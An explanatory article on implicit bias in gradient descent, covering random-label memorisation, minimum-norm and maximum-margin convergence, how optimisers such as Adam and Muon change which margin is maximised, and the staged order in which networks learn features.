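# Implicit bias in gradient descent and which solutions training finds

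## Training as a choice among many solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. An image classifier combines a picture's pixel values with the weights through a series of layers and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. In a large network, very many different settings of the weights match all the examples, and two such settings can give different labels to a new picture. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training method to arrive at some of these solutions rather than others, although nothing in the training objective favours them.

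### Loss, gradient and curvature

The training objective is a *loss*: a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the loss they produce. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. *Gradient descent* starts somewhere, usually at small random weights, and repeatedly takes a step against the gradient:

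w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. With a million examples, computing the exact gradient once requires a pass through all of them, so practitioners mostly use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), in which each step uses the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the data.

Gradient descent updates the weights using only the local slope of the loss, so it stops wherever the gradient is zero. That point may be a *minimum*, where no small move lowers the loss, or a *saddle point*, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps distinguish the two. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of weights. The largest eigenvalue is called the *sharpness*, and a minimum with low sharpness is called *flat*.

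Even a network with only two weights in sequence, u and v, has a saddle point. Suppose its output for input x is uvx and it is trained to output 1 when x is 1, with loss ½(uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, both partial derivatives of the loss are zero. Raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues −1 and +1.

### More weights than examples

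Each training example imposes a condition on the weights. When there are many more weights than conditions, there are usually infinitely many ways to satisfy all the conditions at once. A setting of the weights that fits every training example is an *interpolating solution*. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each.

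The purpose of fitting the training examples is to get a network that *generalises*, meaning that it also gets new inputs right. Generalisation is usually tested on *in-distribution* data, which are held back from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* data come from different conditions, such as another hospital's scanner, or drawings instead of photographs. Most theory of generalisation covers only the in-distribution case, and assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption, though not one at stake in the puzzle that follows.

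### The random-label experiment

Older statistical advice was to keep a model small or penalise its complexity, because a model flexible enough to fit anything will fit the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this describes neural networks. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with one drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. Then they trained ordinary networks on these images with the same optimiser and settings they used with the true labels.

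All of the networks in the table below reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels without any added regularisation. Accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
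| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. The networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing that carries over to new images, because the labels had no pattern to learn. Memorising them took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

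The same network, with the same training method and the same perfect fit to its data, generalises well in one case and not at all in the other. Neither the network's size nor its perfect fit can explain the difference, because both are the same in the two cases. The result also makes several classical guarantees uninformative. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so the resulting bound on test error is too loose to be useful.

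Suppose someone trains the small Inception network on the 50,000 training images with their true labels, together with the 10,000 test images, deliberately mislabelled. Since the network can memorise 50,000 random labels, it can very probably fit this mixture as well. Its weights would then give perfect accuracy on the ordinary training data and near-zero accuracy on the test data. Bad interpolating solutions therefore almost certainly exist for the real task, but ordinary training does not end at them.

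Newer studies have measured how much networks can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style language models on uniformly random data and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers on random labels, so the figure depends a good deal on the set-up. The 50,000 random labels in the CIFAR-10 test, drawn from ten classes, carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each weight of the small Inception network. If convolutional networks have even roughly similar capacities, the test used only a small part of the network's capacity.

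The idea that the optimiser might be responsible is slightly older than the experiment. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer and no regularisation at increasing widths. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as more units were added, even in a variant with 5% of the labels randomised. The extra units could not improve the fit to the training data and, on the textbook view, should have made overfitting worse.

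Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that most global minima of a large network would overfit badly and that the optimisation directs training towards one of low complexity, perhaps measured by the size of the weights. They offered this as a possible explanation, without proof, and the field has worked on the question since. They also tried a method that uses the whole dataset at every step and saw almost identical behaviour, so the randomness of SGD is unlikely to explain how their networks behaved.

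Not everyone finds any of this mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the same pattern with much simpler models. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, draws a sensible curve through structured data and can also fit pure noise. Wilson also points to a type of guarantee that is decades old. Give each possible model h a prior weight P(h) before looking at the data. For errors scored between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

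test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

This depends on the prior weight of the model that training returned, not on the capacity of the whole class of models. A model may have a high prior weight because it compresses to a small file, for instance.

It seems right that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions is enough, and that no new mathematics is needed to see why. But the polynomial's loss explicitly includes that preference, while the unregularised networks' loss does not. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that bounds of this kind are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The bound doesn't explain why gradient descent would return a compressible network when incompressible ones fit equally well.

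### What counts as implicit bias

Implicit bias, often called "implicit regularisation", is a training procedure's preference among solutions with equal training loss that does not come from any term in the loss. The procedure includes the update rule, step size, batch size and starting weights. In the ideal case, theorists can express this preference as a function R(w) such that training ends at the solution with the smallest R among all those with zero loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes finding such a function as the goal for problems where zero loss is attainable.

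*Explicit regularisation* changes the loss itself. Weight decay, the most common kind, in effect adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights. Two solutions that fit the data equally well can then have different losses, and the solution with the lowest loss may fit the data less well but have smaller weights. Implicit bias only selects among solutions that fit equally well. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay and randomly cropped training images together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. This gain is useful but small compared with the rise from 10% to 85.75% that the network achieved without either.

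The architecture also contributes a bias. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, which rules out many functions that a fully connected network can represent and makes others easy to express. The effect can be large. In the table, the fully connected network has slightly more weights than the small Inception network and also fits the training data perfectly, but it scores 33 points lower on the test. The data matter too, because a bias helps only if it suits the task, and no bias would have helped on random labels.

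An implicit bias need not favor solutions that generalize well. For linear models, SGD ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest weights, but smaller weights do not always mean lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images with a wavelet transform, the size of the smallest solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell by half.

### A worked example with two weights

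Rigorous results on implicit bias mostly concern simple settings, such as linear or shallow networks, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. The simplest of them fits on a page. Take a model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example: input (1, 2), correct output 5. Every solution of

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fits it perfectly. These solutions form a line that contains (5, 0), (1, 2), (3.4, 0.8) and infinitely many other points.

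Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the error and ½r² the loss. The slope of the loss is r with respect to w₁ and 2r with respect to w₂, so the gradient is r·(1, 2) and every step is a multiple of the data vector (1, 2). Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, where η is the learning rate, so the error halves at each step when η = 0.1. From (0, 0), the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2).

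If training starts from (3, 0) instead, the initial error is −2. The weights can still move only along (1, 2), so they end at (3, 0) + c·(1, 2) for some c. The error is zero when 3 + 5c = 5, so c = 0.4 and the endpoint is (3.4, 0.8). The two runs use the same data, loss and update rule but reach different solutions.

Moving the weights along (2, −1), the direction perpendicular to the data vector, does not change the model's output on the training example. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and training never alters that part of the starting point. The quantity 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 0 throughout the first run and at 6 throughout the second. By Pythagoras, each run ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Because the first run starts at (0, 0), it ends at the smallest solution, (1, 2), which has length 2.24. The second run ends at (3.4, 0.8), which has length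 3.49.

The Hessian is the same at every point on the line, with eigenvalue 5 along (1, 2) and 0 along (2, −1). All the solutions are therefore equally flat, so curvature cannot explain why gradient descent reached this one.

The argument holds for any number of weights and examples. *Implicit Regularization* (Sutherland, 2023) proves that if the step size is small enough, gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss converges to the interpolating solution nearest its starting point, provided one exists. SGD steps are also combinations of data vectors, so if SGD reaches zero loss, it reaches the same solution.

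Weight decay, by comparison, adds an explicit penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which moves the minimum to 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). This worsens the fit: with λ = 1, the model outputs 4.17 instead of 5. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimum approaches (1, 2), the point that gradient descent reached from (0, 0) with no penalty. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the same equivalence for linear least squares in general.

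Zhao also shows how easily the preference changes. Suppose that the network stores two numbers u₁ and u₂, uses their squares as its weights, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and is trained by gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ with very small steps. By the chain rule, each weight moves at a rate proportional to its size, and w₂ grows by a given factor in half the time that w₁ needs. If both weights start at 0.001, training ends near (0.05, 2.48). As the shared starting value shrinks toward zero, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum w₁ + w₂ of any solution without negative weights. The training example, the loss on w₁ and w₂, and the use of gradient descent are unchanged. Changing how the network represents its weights was enough to replace a preference for small weights with one for few nonzero weights, so it is hard to attribute the bias to gradient descent alone.

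### Why the choice matters

All of these solutions output 5 on the training input. On the new input (1, 0), the solution (1, 2) outputs 1, (3.4, 0.8) outputs 3.4, and (0, 2.5) outputs 0. A test may not reveal these differences. If the second number is twice the first in every training and test input, all the solutions agree on every in-distribution input, and a perfect test score doesn't show which one training found. Their outputs differ only when conditions change and the second number is no longer twice the first.

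The same ambiguity arises in large networks, but it involves features rather than single numbers. For example, an image classifier can get its training labels right by using either the animal or the grass behind it. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should therefore choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. In one small demonstration, they trained networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, which rescales the gradient using correlations between weights, retained the earlier versions better than those trained with SGD or AdamW. The researchers decided when to stop training on each version by test error rather than at equal training loss, so the result is only suggestive evidence about which perfect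 fit each optimiser finds.

For agents that act together, a new partner can expose the difference between solutions, just as a new input can. Two agents from separate training runs may each score perfectly with their own training partners but fail together because they learned incompatible conventions.

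## Smallest norm and widest margin: what gradient descent provably converges to

In the two-weight regression example, gradient descent converged to a finite solution, the one nearest its starting point. Most classifiers train on a loss that has no finite minimizer. A linear classifier assigns an input x to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. For an example with label y, the *logistic loss* is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which falls towards zero as y w·x grows but never reaches it. If we write z = yx for each training example, the classifier is right whenever w·z is positive.

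Suppose the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some w gets every example right. Doubling that w doubles every w·z and lowers the loss, however large w already is, so gradient descent drives the weights to infinity. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w. Infinitely many directions separate the data, and the loss goes to zero along all of them. The implicit bias is whatever determines which direction the weights grow in.

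### The maximum-margin theorem

The *margin* of w is the smallest value of w·z over the training examples, divided by the length of w. Geometrically, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the widest margin. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

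w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w with w·z ≥ 1 on every example, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The first term therefore dominates, and the gap between the directions of w(t) and ŵ shrinks roughly like 1/ln t. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, finds the same direction by explicitly maximising the margin. Gradient descent finds it even though neither the margin nor the length of the weights appears in the loss. Unlike the solution in regression, this direction doesn't depend on the starting point.

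This happens because, as the weights grow during training, only the examples with the smallest margin, the *support vectors*, still contribute noticeably to the gradient. The exponential loss e^(−w·z) is a simpler stand-in for the logistic loss and behaves like it when w·z is large. With this loss, each example pushes the weights along its own z with strength e^(−w·z). If w has length r and direction u, an example with u·z = 2 pushes e^(−r) times as hard as one with u·z = 1. That ratio is 0.37 at r = 1 and 0.00005 at r = 10.

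Every late step is thus a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. The early steps become negligible as the total grows, so the limiting direction is also such a sum. For the problem of finding the shortest w with every w·z ≥ 1, this property and the constraints are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints. The problem is convex (it has no local optima other than the global one), so any w that satisfies them is optimal. The full proof by Soudry and colleagues also shows that the direction converges.

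The argument works only if the loss has an exponential tail. With a loss like 1/(w·z), the example with the smaller margin would push four times as hard as the other, however large the weights became. Soudry and colleagues report later work confirming that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

### How slow the convergence is

Two examples are enough to see the speed. Let z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 3), and start from zero weights with very small steps, so that t is the number of steps times the step size. The two weights then evolve separately, and the equations have an exact solution:

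w₁ = ln(1 + t),  w₂ = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t)

| t | Loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.49 |
| 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.386 |
| 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.360 |
| limit | 0 | 0.333 |

The larger example, z₂, dominates the first steps, so the weights initially move along (1, 3), where the margin is 0.32. Once the loss on z₂ is small, z₁ supplies most of the gradient, and the direction turns toward (3, 1), where the margin is 0.95. Most of this turn happens early. After that, halving the remaining gap in direction requires squaring the training time, so the gap is 0.053 at t = 10⁶ and 0.026 at t = 10¹². A third example at (2, 2) would hardly matter by then, since at t = 10⁶ it would contribute only about 10⁻¹⁷ to the gradient, compared with 10⁻⁶ from z₁.

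Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for much longer than usual. The theorem does not cover such a network, but the pattern looks similar.

| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

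Validation loss, measured on held-out images, more than doubled while the error rate fell. The theorem explains why in the linear case. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, growing weights increase the confidence of that wrong prediction, and its loss rises like ln t. Stopping when validation loss turns upwards may therefore be too soon, and Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate instead. But nearly all the improvement came before epoch 400, and the tenfold longer run after that gained only 0.2 percentage points.

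Real training runs stop long before the limit. Vardi points out that getting within a distance γ of the maximum-margin direction takes a number of steps exponential in 1/γ. Good generalisation may not require getting that close. In a result by Shamir that Vardi describes, gradient descent reaches a large enough margin on most of the examples much earlier. The theorem does not apply when training never fits every example, as in language-model pretraining, where the same words can precede different continuations.

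### A different step rule maximises a different margin

Computing the margin involves dividing by the length of w, which can be measured in several norms. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Each norm has its own *steepest descent* method, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size in that norm. The L2 method is gradient descent. The L1 method is greedy coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. The L∞ method is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope to choose the direction.

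With a single training example z = (1, 2), the gradient is always parallel to (1, 2). From zero weights, gradient descent therefore moves in direction (1, 2), coordinate descent in direction (0, 1) and sign descent in direction (1, 1). The table gives w·z divided by each norm.

| Method | Direction | L2 margin | L1 margin | L∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
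| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

Each method reaches the widest margin in its own norm, and the proof is short when there is only one example. By definition, a step of size 1 can raise w·z by at most γ, the maximum margin in that norm, and steepest descent achieves this at every step. After T steps, w·z equals Tγ, while the norm of w is at most T because each step has size 1. The margin is therefore at least γ, which is the most any weights can achieve. In follow-up work summarised by Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and others extended the result to any separable dataset under the exponential loss.

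All three classifiers label the training example correctly. On the new input (3, −1), the coordinate descent classifier predicts the opposite class from the other two. On (3, −2), the sign descent classifier disagrees with the other two.

### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Consistent with this, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam converges to the maximum L∞ margin on separable data with a decaying step size. It also converges faster than plain gradient descent, and its gap to the maximum margin can shrink almost as fast as t^(−1/3). Adam is faster because the rescaling keeps its steps from shrinking with the gradient. Dividing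 each gradient descent step by the gradient's length speeds up gradient descent in the same way, and it still converges to the maximum L2 margin.

Practical versions of Adam add a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the proof leaves it out. Once the gradients are far smaller than this constant, the denominator hardly changes and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so the practical algorithm eventually converges to the L2 maximum-margin solution. In experiments, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, found that the weights first approached the L∞ solution and later drifted towards the L2 one. They judge that the second phase takes unrealistically long to arrive, which seems a fair reason to consider the theorem without the constant more useful.

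Batch size can also affect which margin an optimizer maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the maximum-L2-margin solution when it sees one example at a time. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the maximum-L∞-margin solution at any batch size.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along different perpendicular directions. The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value, while the *Frobenius norm* is the L2 length of all the matrix's entries. In its ideal form, Muon replaces every non-zero singular value of the update with 1, which makes it the matrix counterpart of sign descent. In a revised version of the same work, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025),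 Fan and colleagues proved that ideal Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin of a linear classifier with several classes.

Muon as used in practice only approximates this. It divides the gradient matrix G by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable data this version converges to the maximum-margin solution in the Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does. For a small singular value s, the polynomial is close to 3.4445s, so five applications multiply s by about 485. When G is tiny compared with ε, the update is close to 485G/ε, a fixed multiple of the gradient.

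G counts as tiny here only if its length is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and few training runs get near that. The logistic-loss theorem also assumes a very small step size. With the default settings and inputs of length 1, it must be less than a hundredth of ε, or under 10⁻⁹, which is far below any learning rate in use. So the result is correct about the limit but probably has little bearing on ordinary training.

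Before the limit, the direction can maximise neither the Frobenius margin nor the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues show this with a single example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution weights the two entries 2 to 1, and the spectral solution weights them equally. With ε set to zero, five rounds of the standard polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the entry that was smaller in the data gets the larger weight. Wu and colleagues also show how to recover the spectral limit by using a different polynomial and slowly increasing the number of rounds during training.

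### Deep networks and KKT points

Extending the result from linear classifiers to deep networks relies on *homogeneity*, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^k, for some fixed k. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are homogeneous if they lack bias terms and skip connections, and k is then the number of layers. As with linear classifiers, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights. The margin becomes the smallest correct output divided by the k-th power of the weights' length.

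Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied training from the moment when the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right. They replaced the margin by a smoothed version,

ln(1/loss) / ‖w‖^k

which approaches the true margin as the weights grow. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the smoothed margin never falls from then on. To prove this, they split the motion of the weights into growing longer and turning. The logarithm of the smoothed margin rises, per unit of growth in ln‖w‖, by at least k times the square of the turning rate. The margin therefore increases whenever the direction changes. Since the margin has a ceiling, the turning must eventually die down, and Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights settle towards is that of a KKT point of the maximum-margin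 problem. A similar result holds for gradient descent with finite steps if the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

A KKT point is the optimum for a linear classifier, but the problem is no longer convex for a deep network. There, the KKT conditions mean only that no small change improves the solution to first order, just as a zero gradient can occur at a saddle as well as a minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that gradient flow does reach the global optimum in fully connected networks without any nonlinearity. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, however, it can converge to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum, and for some datasets this happens with positive probability from random starting weights.

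A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and both training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), belong to the positive class. If the second unit starts out pointing downwards, it outputs zero on both inputs, receives no gradient and never moves. The first unit must then fit both inputs alone, and it ends up pointing along (0, 1). To output 1 on each input, it needs weights with a squared length of 8, whereas two units, one for each input, would need a total of only 3.9. The one-unit solution is not a local optimum, because switching on the second unit even slightly would allow the total squared length to shrink, but gradient flow cannot switch that unit on.

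Gradient descent is therefore guaranteed to tend towards wide margins, but not to maximise them. It is unclear how much this explains about generalisation. For linear classifiers, a wide margin gives a standard bound on test error for data from the same source as the training set. Vardi notes that comparable bounds exist for deep networks, but that nobody knows whether they are tight enough to matter in practice. A classifier can also achieve a wide margin by relying on a shortcut feature.

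Convergence is slow here too. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising slowly. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard floating-point arithmetic to represent. The limiting result does not depend on the starting weights, but they matter for any run that stops earlier. Vardi describes an analysis of networks with diagonal weight matrices, which are closely related to the squared-weight model in which gradient descent found sparse solutions. In the limit, training these networks favours sparse classifiers. If training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰ and the starting weights are large enough, it favours a small L2 norm instead.

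Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the connection between optimiser and norm to deep networks. Adam without its constant converges to a KKT point of the L∞ problem. Ideal Muon converges to a KKT point of the problem whose norm is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. The proofs assume a smooth network, a decaying learning rate and weights that converge in direction, though nobody has yet proved that the weights do so under these optimisers. They also trained small networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with normalised steps had the widest L2 margin, Muon the widest spectral margin, and Signum the widest L∞ margin, followed by Adam. ReLU networks showed the same ordering, although the theorem does not cover them. Networks with skip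 connections, which include nearly all current language models, are not homogeneous, and theorists have results for only some of them.

### Regression with ReLU units

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero converges exactly to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. This guarantee fails for even a single ReLU unit. When the unit's weighted sum is negative for an example, the unit outputs zero and the example stops contributing to the gradient, but its earlier contributions remain in the weights.

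How much damage this does depends on the data, as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. Earlier work had settled two extremes. If the input vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another, training ends at the minimum-norm solution. In the worst case, which can occur with only three examples of three features each, no general characterisation is possible, and the only guarantee is that training ends at most twice as far from its start as the nearest solution. Lai and colleagues studied networks of one or two units on random inputs with many more features than examples, which are nearly perpendicular. With high probability, gradient descent then ends near the minimum-norm solution but not at it, at a distance of order √(n/d) for n examples with d independent features of unit variance.

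With 100 examples and a million features, the stated rate gives a gap of about 0.01. However, if the labels are of ordinary size, the minimum-norm solution itself has a length of order √(n/d), so the rate does not show that the gap shrinks relative to the solution. The theory also requires d to be at least of order n², which is more features than most real datasets have.

### Where no regulariser fits

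In all these results, training minimises some measure of size among the solutions that fit the data. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) examines whether this kind of account can explain generalisation in stochastic convex optimisation, where each example contributes a bowl-shaped loss and the aim is a low average loss on new examples. The paper constructs a problem in which no single regulariser, fixed in advance for all data sources, can account for how well SGD generalises. A second construction rules out a broad class of regularisers that may depend on the data source, including all strongly convex ones. Both problems were built for this purpose and don't contradict the regression and margin theorems, but they are evidence against the idea that one hidden penalty explains SGD's success everywhere.

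Another counterexample concerns *matrix factorisation*, in which gradient descent fits some entries of a matrix by adjusting two or more matrices whose product should match them. Gunasekar and others had conjectured that, with tiny starting weights and tiny steps, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. In 2020 Razin and Cohen gave a counterexample using a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are both 1, whose bottom-right entry is 0, and whose top-left entry, a, is free. Setting a = 0 would give the smallest norm, but under gradient descent every norm goes to infinity.

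Every exact solution has determinant a × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. For suitable starting weights, however, the determinant of the product starts positive, and gradient flow cannot change its sign. If b is the current bottom-right entry, then b approaches 0 and the off-diagonal entries approach 1 as the fit improves. A positive determinant requires ab to exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, which is close to 1, so a must grow without limit, roughly as fast as 1/b. Meanwhile, the matrix gets arbitrarily close to a rank-1 matrix, whose rows are multiples of each other. Training in this example therefore leads toward low rank but not small norm.

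## The order in which features are learned, and how the optimiser changes it

The margin theorems describe the end of training, which few real runs come near. Before that point, a network's behaviour depends on which features it has learned so far. Gradient descent from small weights tends to learn features from strongest to weakest. When several solutions fit the data, this order can determine which one training reaches.

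### Why strong features come first

Take a linear network with two layers and follow a single feature through it. The first layer multiplies the feature by a weight a and the second multiplies the result by b, so the network responds to the feature with strength u = ab. Let s be the strength that fits the data best, and let the loss be ½(s − ab)². Under gradient flow,

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

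If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Then u = a², and the chain rule gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a feature with small weights in both layers gets almost no gradient. While u is much smaller than s, it grows like e^(2st), so a larger target means faster growth. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

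u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting strength. The curve reaches half its target at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). From u₀ = 0.001, the feature with s = 4 is half learned at t = 1.04 and the one with s = 1 at t = 3.45. When the strong feature reaches 99% of its target, at t = 1.61, the weak one is still at about 2%.

In a single layer, by contrast, u is itself the weight, so the loss ½(s − u)² gives du/dt = s − u, and both features are half learned at t = 0.69. The weak feature's long delay in the two-layer network comes from multiplying two small weights, so it depends on the network as well as on gradient descent.

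A network with many inputs and outputs has one such equation for each singular direction of the matrix of covariances between inputs and outputs, with the singular value in place of s. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) give a short proof of this standard result in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the singular directions.

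The alignment assumption is mild for gradient descent. Weights grow like e^(st) along a direction of strength s, so the strongest direction soon dominates whatever mixture training began with. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that if the weights start at size ε, by the time they reach order 1 along the top direction, their size along the other directions is about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. With ε = 0.001 and strengths 4 and 1, that is about 0.006.

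### Plateaus, saddle points and rising rank

Smaller starting weights increase the delay between learning the two features. From u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the strong feature is 99% learned at t = 2.5, but the weak one reaches 10% only at t = 5.8. The loss summed over both features starts at 8.5 and falls only from 0.50 to 0.41 between those two times. This looks like a plateau on a training curve, and an observer might conclude that the network has finished learning.

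During the plateau, the weights lie close to a saddle point, where the network fits the strong feature exactly and both weights of the weak one are zero. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that training stays near each saddle for a time of order ln(1/initial size), then moves to the next in a time of order one. Each move adds one or more singular directions, and features of equal strength are learned together. The *rank* of the matrix that the network applies to its input (the number of independent directions it responds to) therefore rises in steps.

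Zhang, Saxe and Latham extend this picture to other architectures. They prove that any point where a narrow network's gradient vanishes has counterparts in a wider network, for instance with zero weights on the extra units. Near such a saddle, a large network computes a function that a smaller one could also compute. In this account, a simple solution is one that needs few units, which means low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few kernels (small filters that slide over an image) in a convolutional network, and few heads (units that each combine information across positions in a sequence) in an attention layer.

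The cause of the ordering also depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the ordering comes from the different values of s in the data. In *linear attention*, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax step, the heads compete, and differences in their starting weights are enough to make them learn at different times. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v². If v starts at 0.02 for one head and 0.01 for another, the first reaches 1 at t = 49, when the second is still just below 0.02. Simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham support this distinction between the architectures. Adding heads shortened the plateaus by narrowing the gaps between neighbouring starting values, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the strengths equal removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in linear attention.

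Large random starting weights weaken or remove the stages. In the two-feature example with u₀ = 0.5, the weak feature is half learned from the start, and the strong one reaches that point at t = 0.24. In general, networks with tanh units probably don't learn in stages, even from small starting weights.

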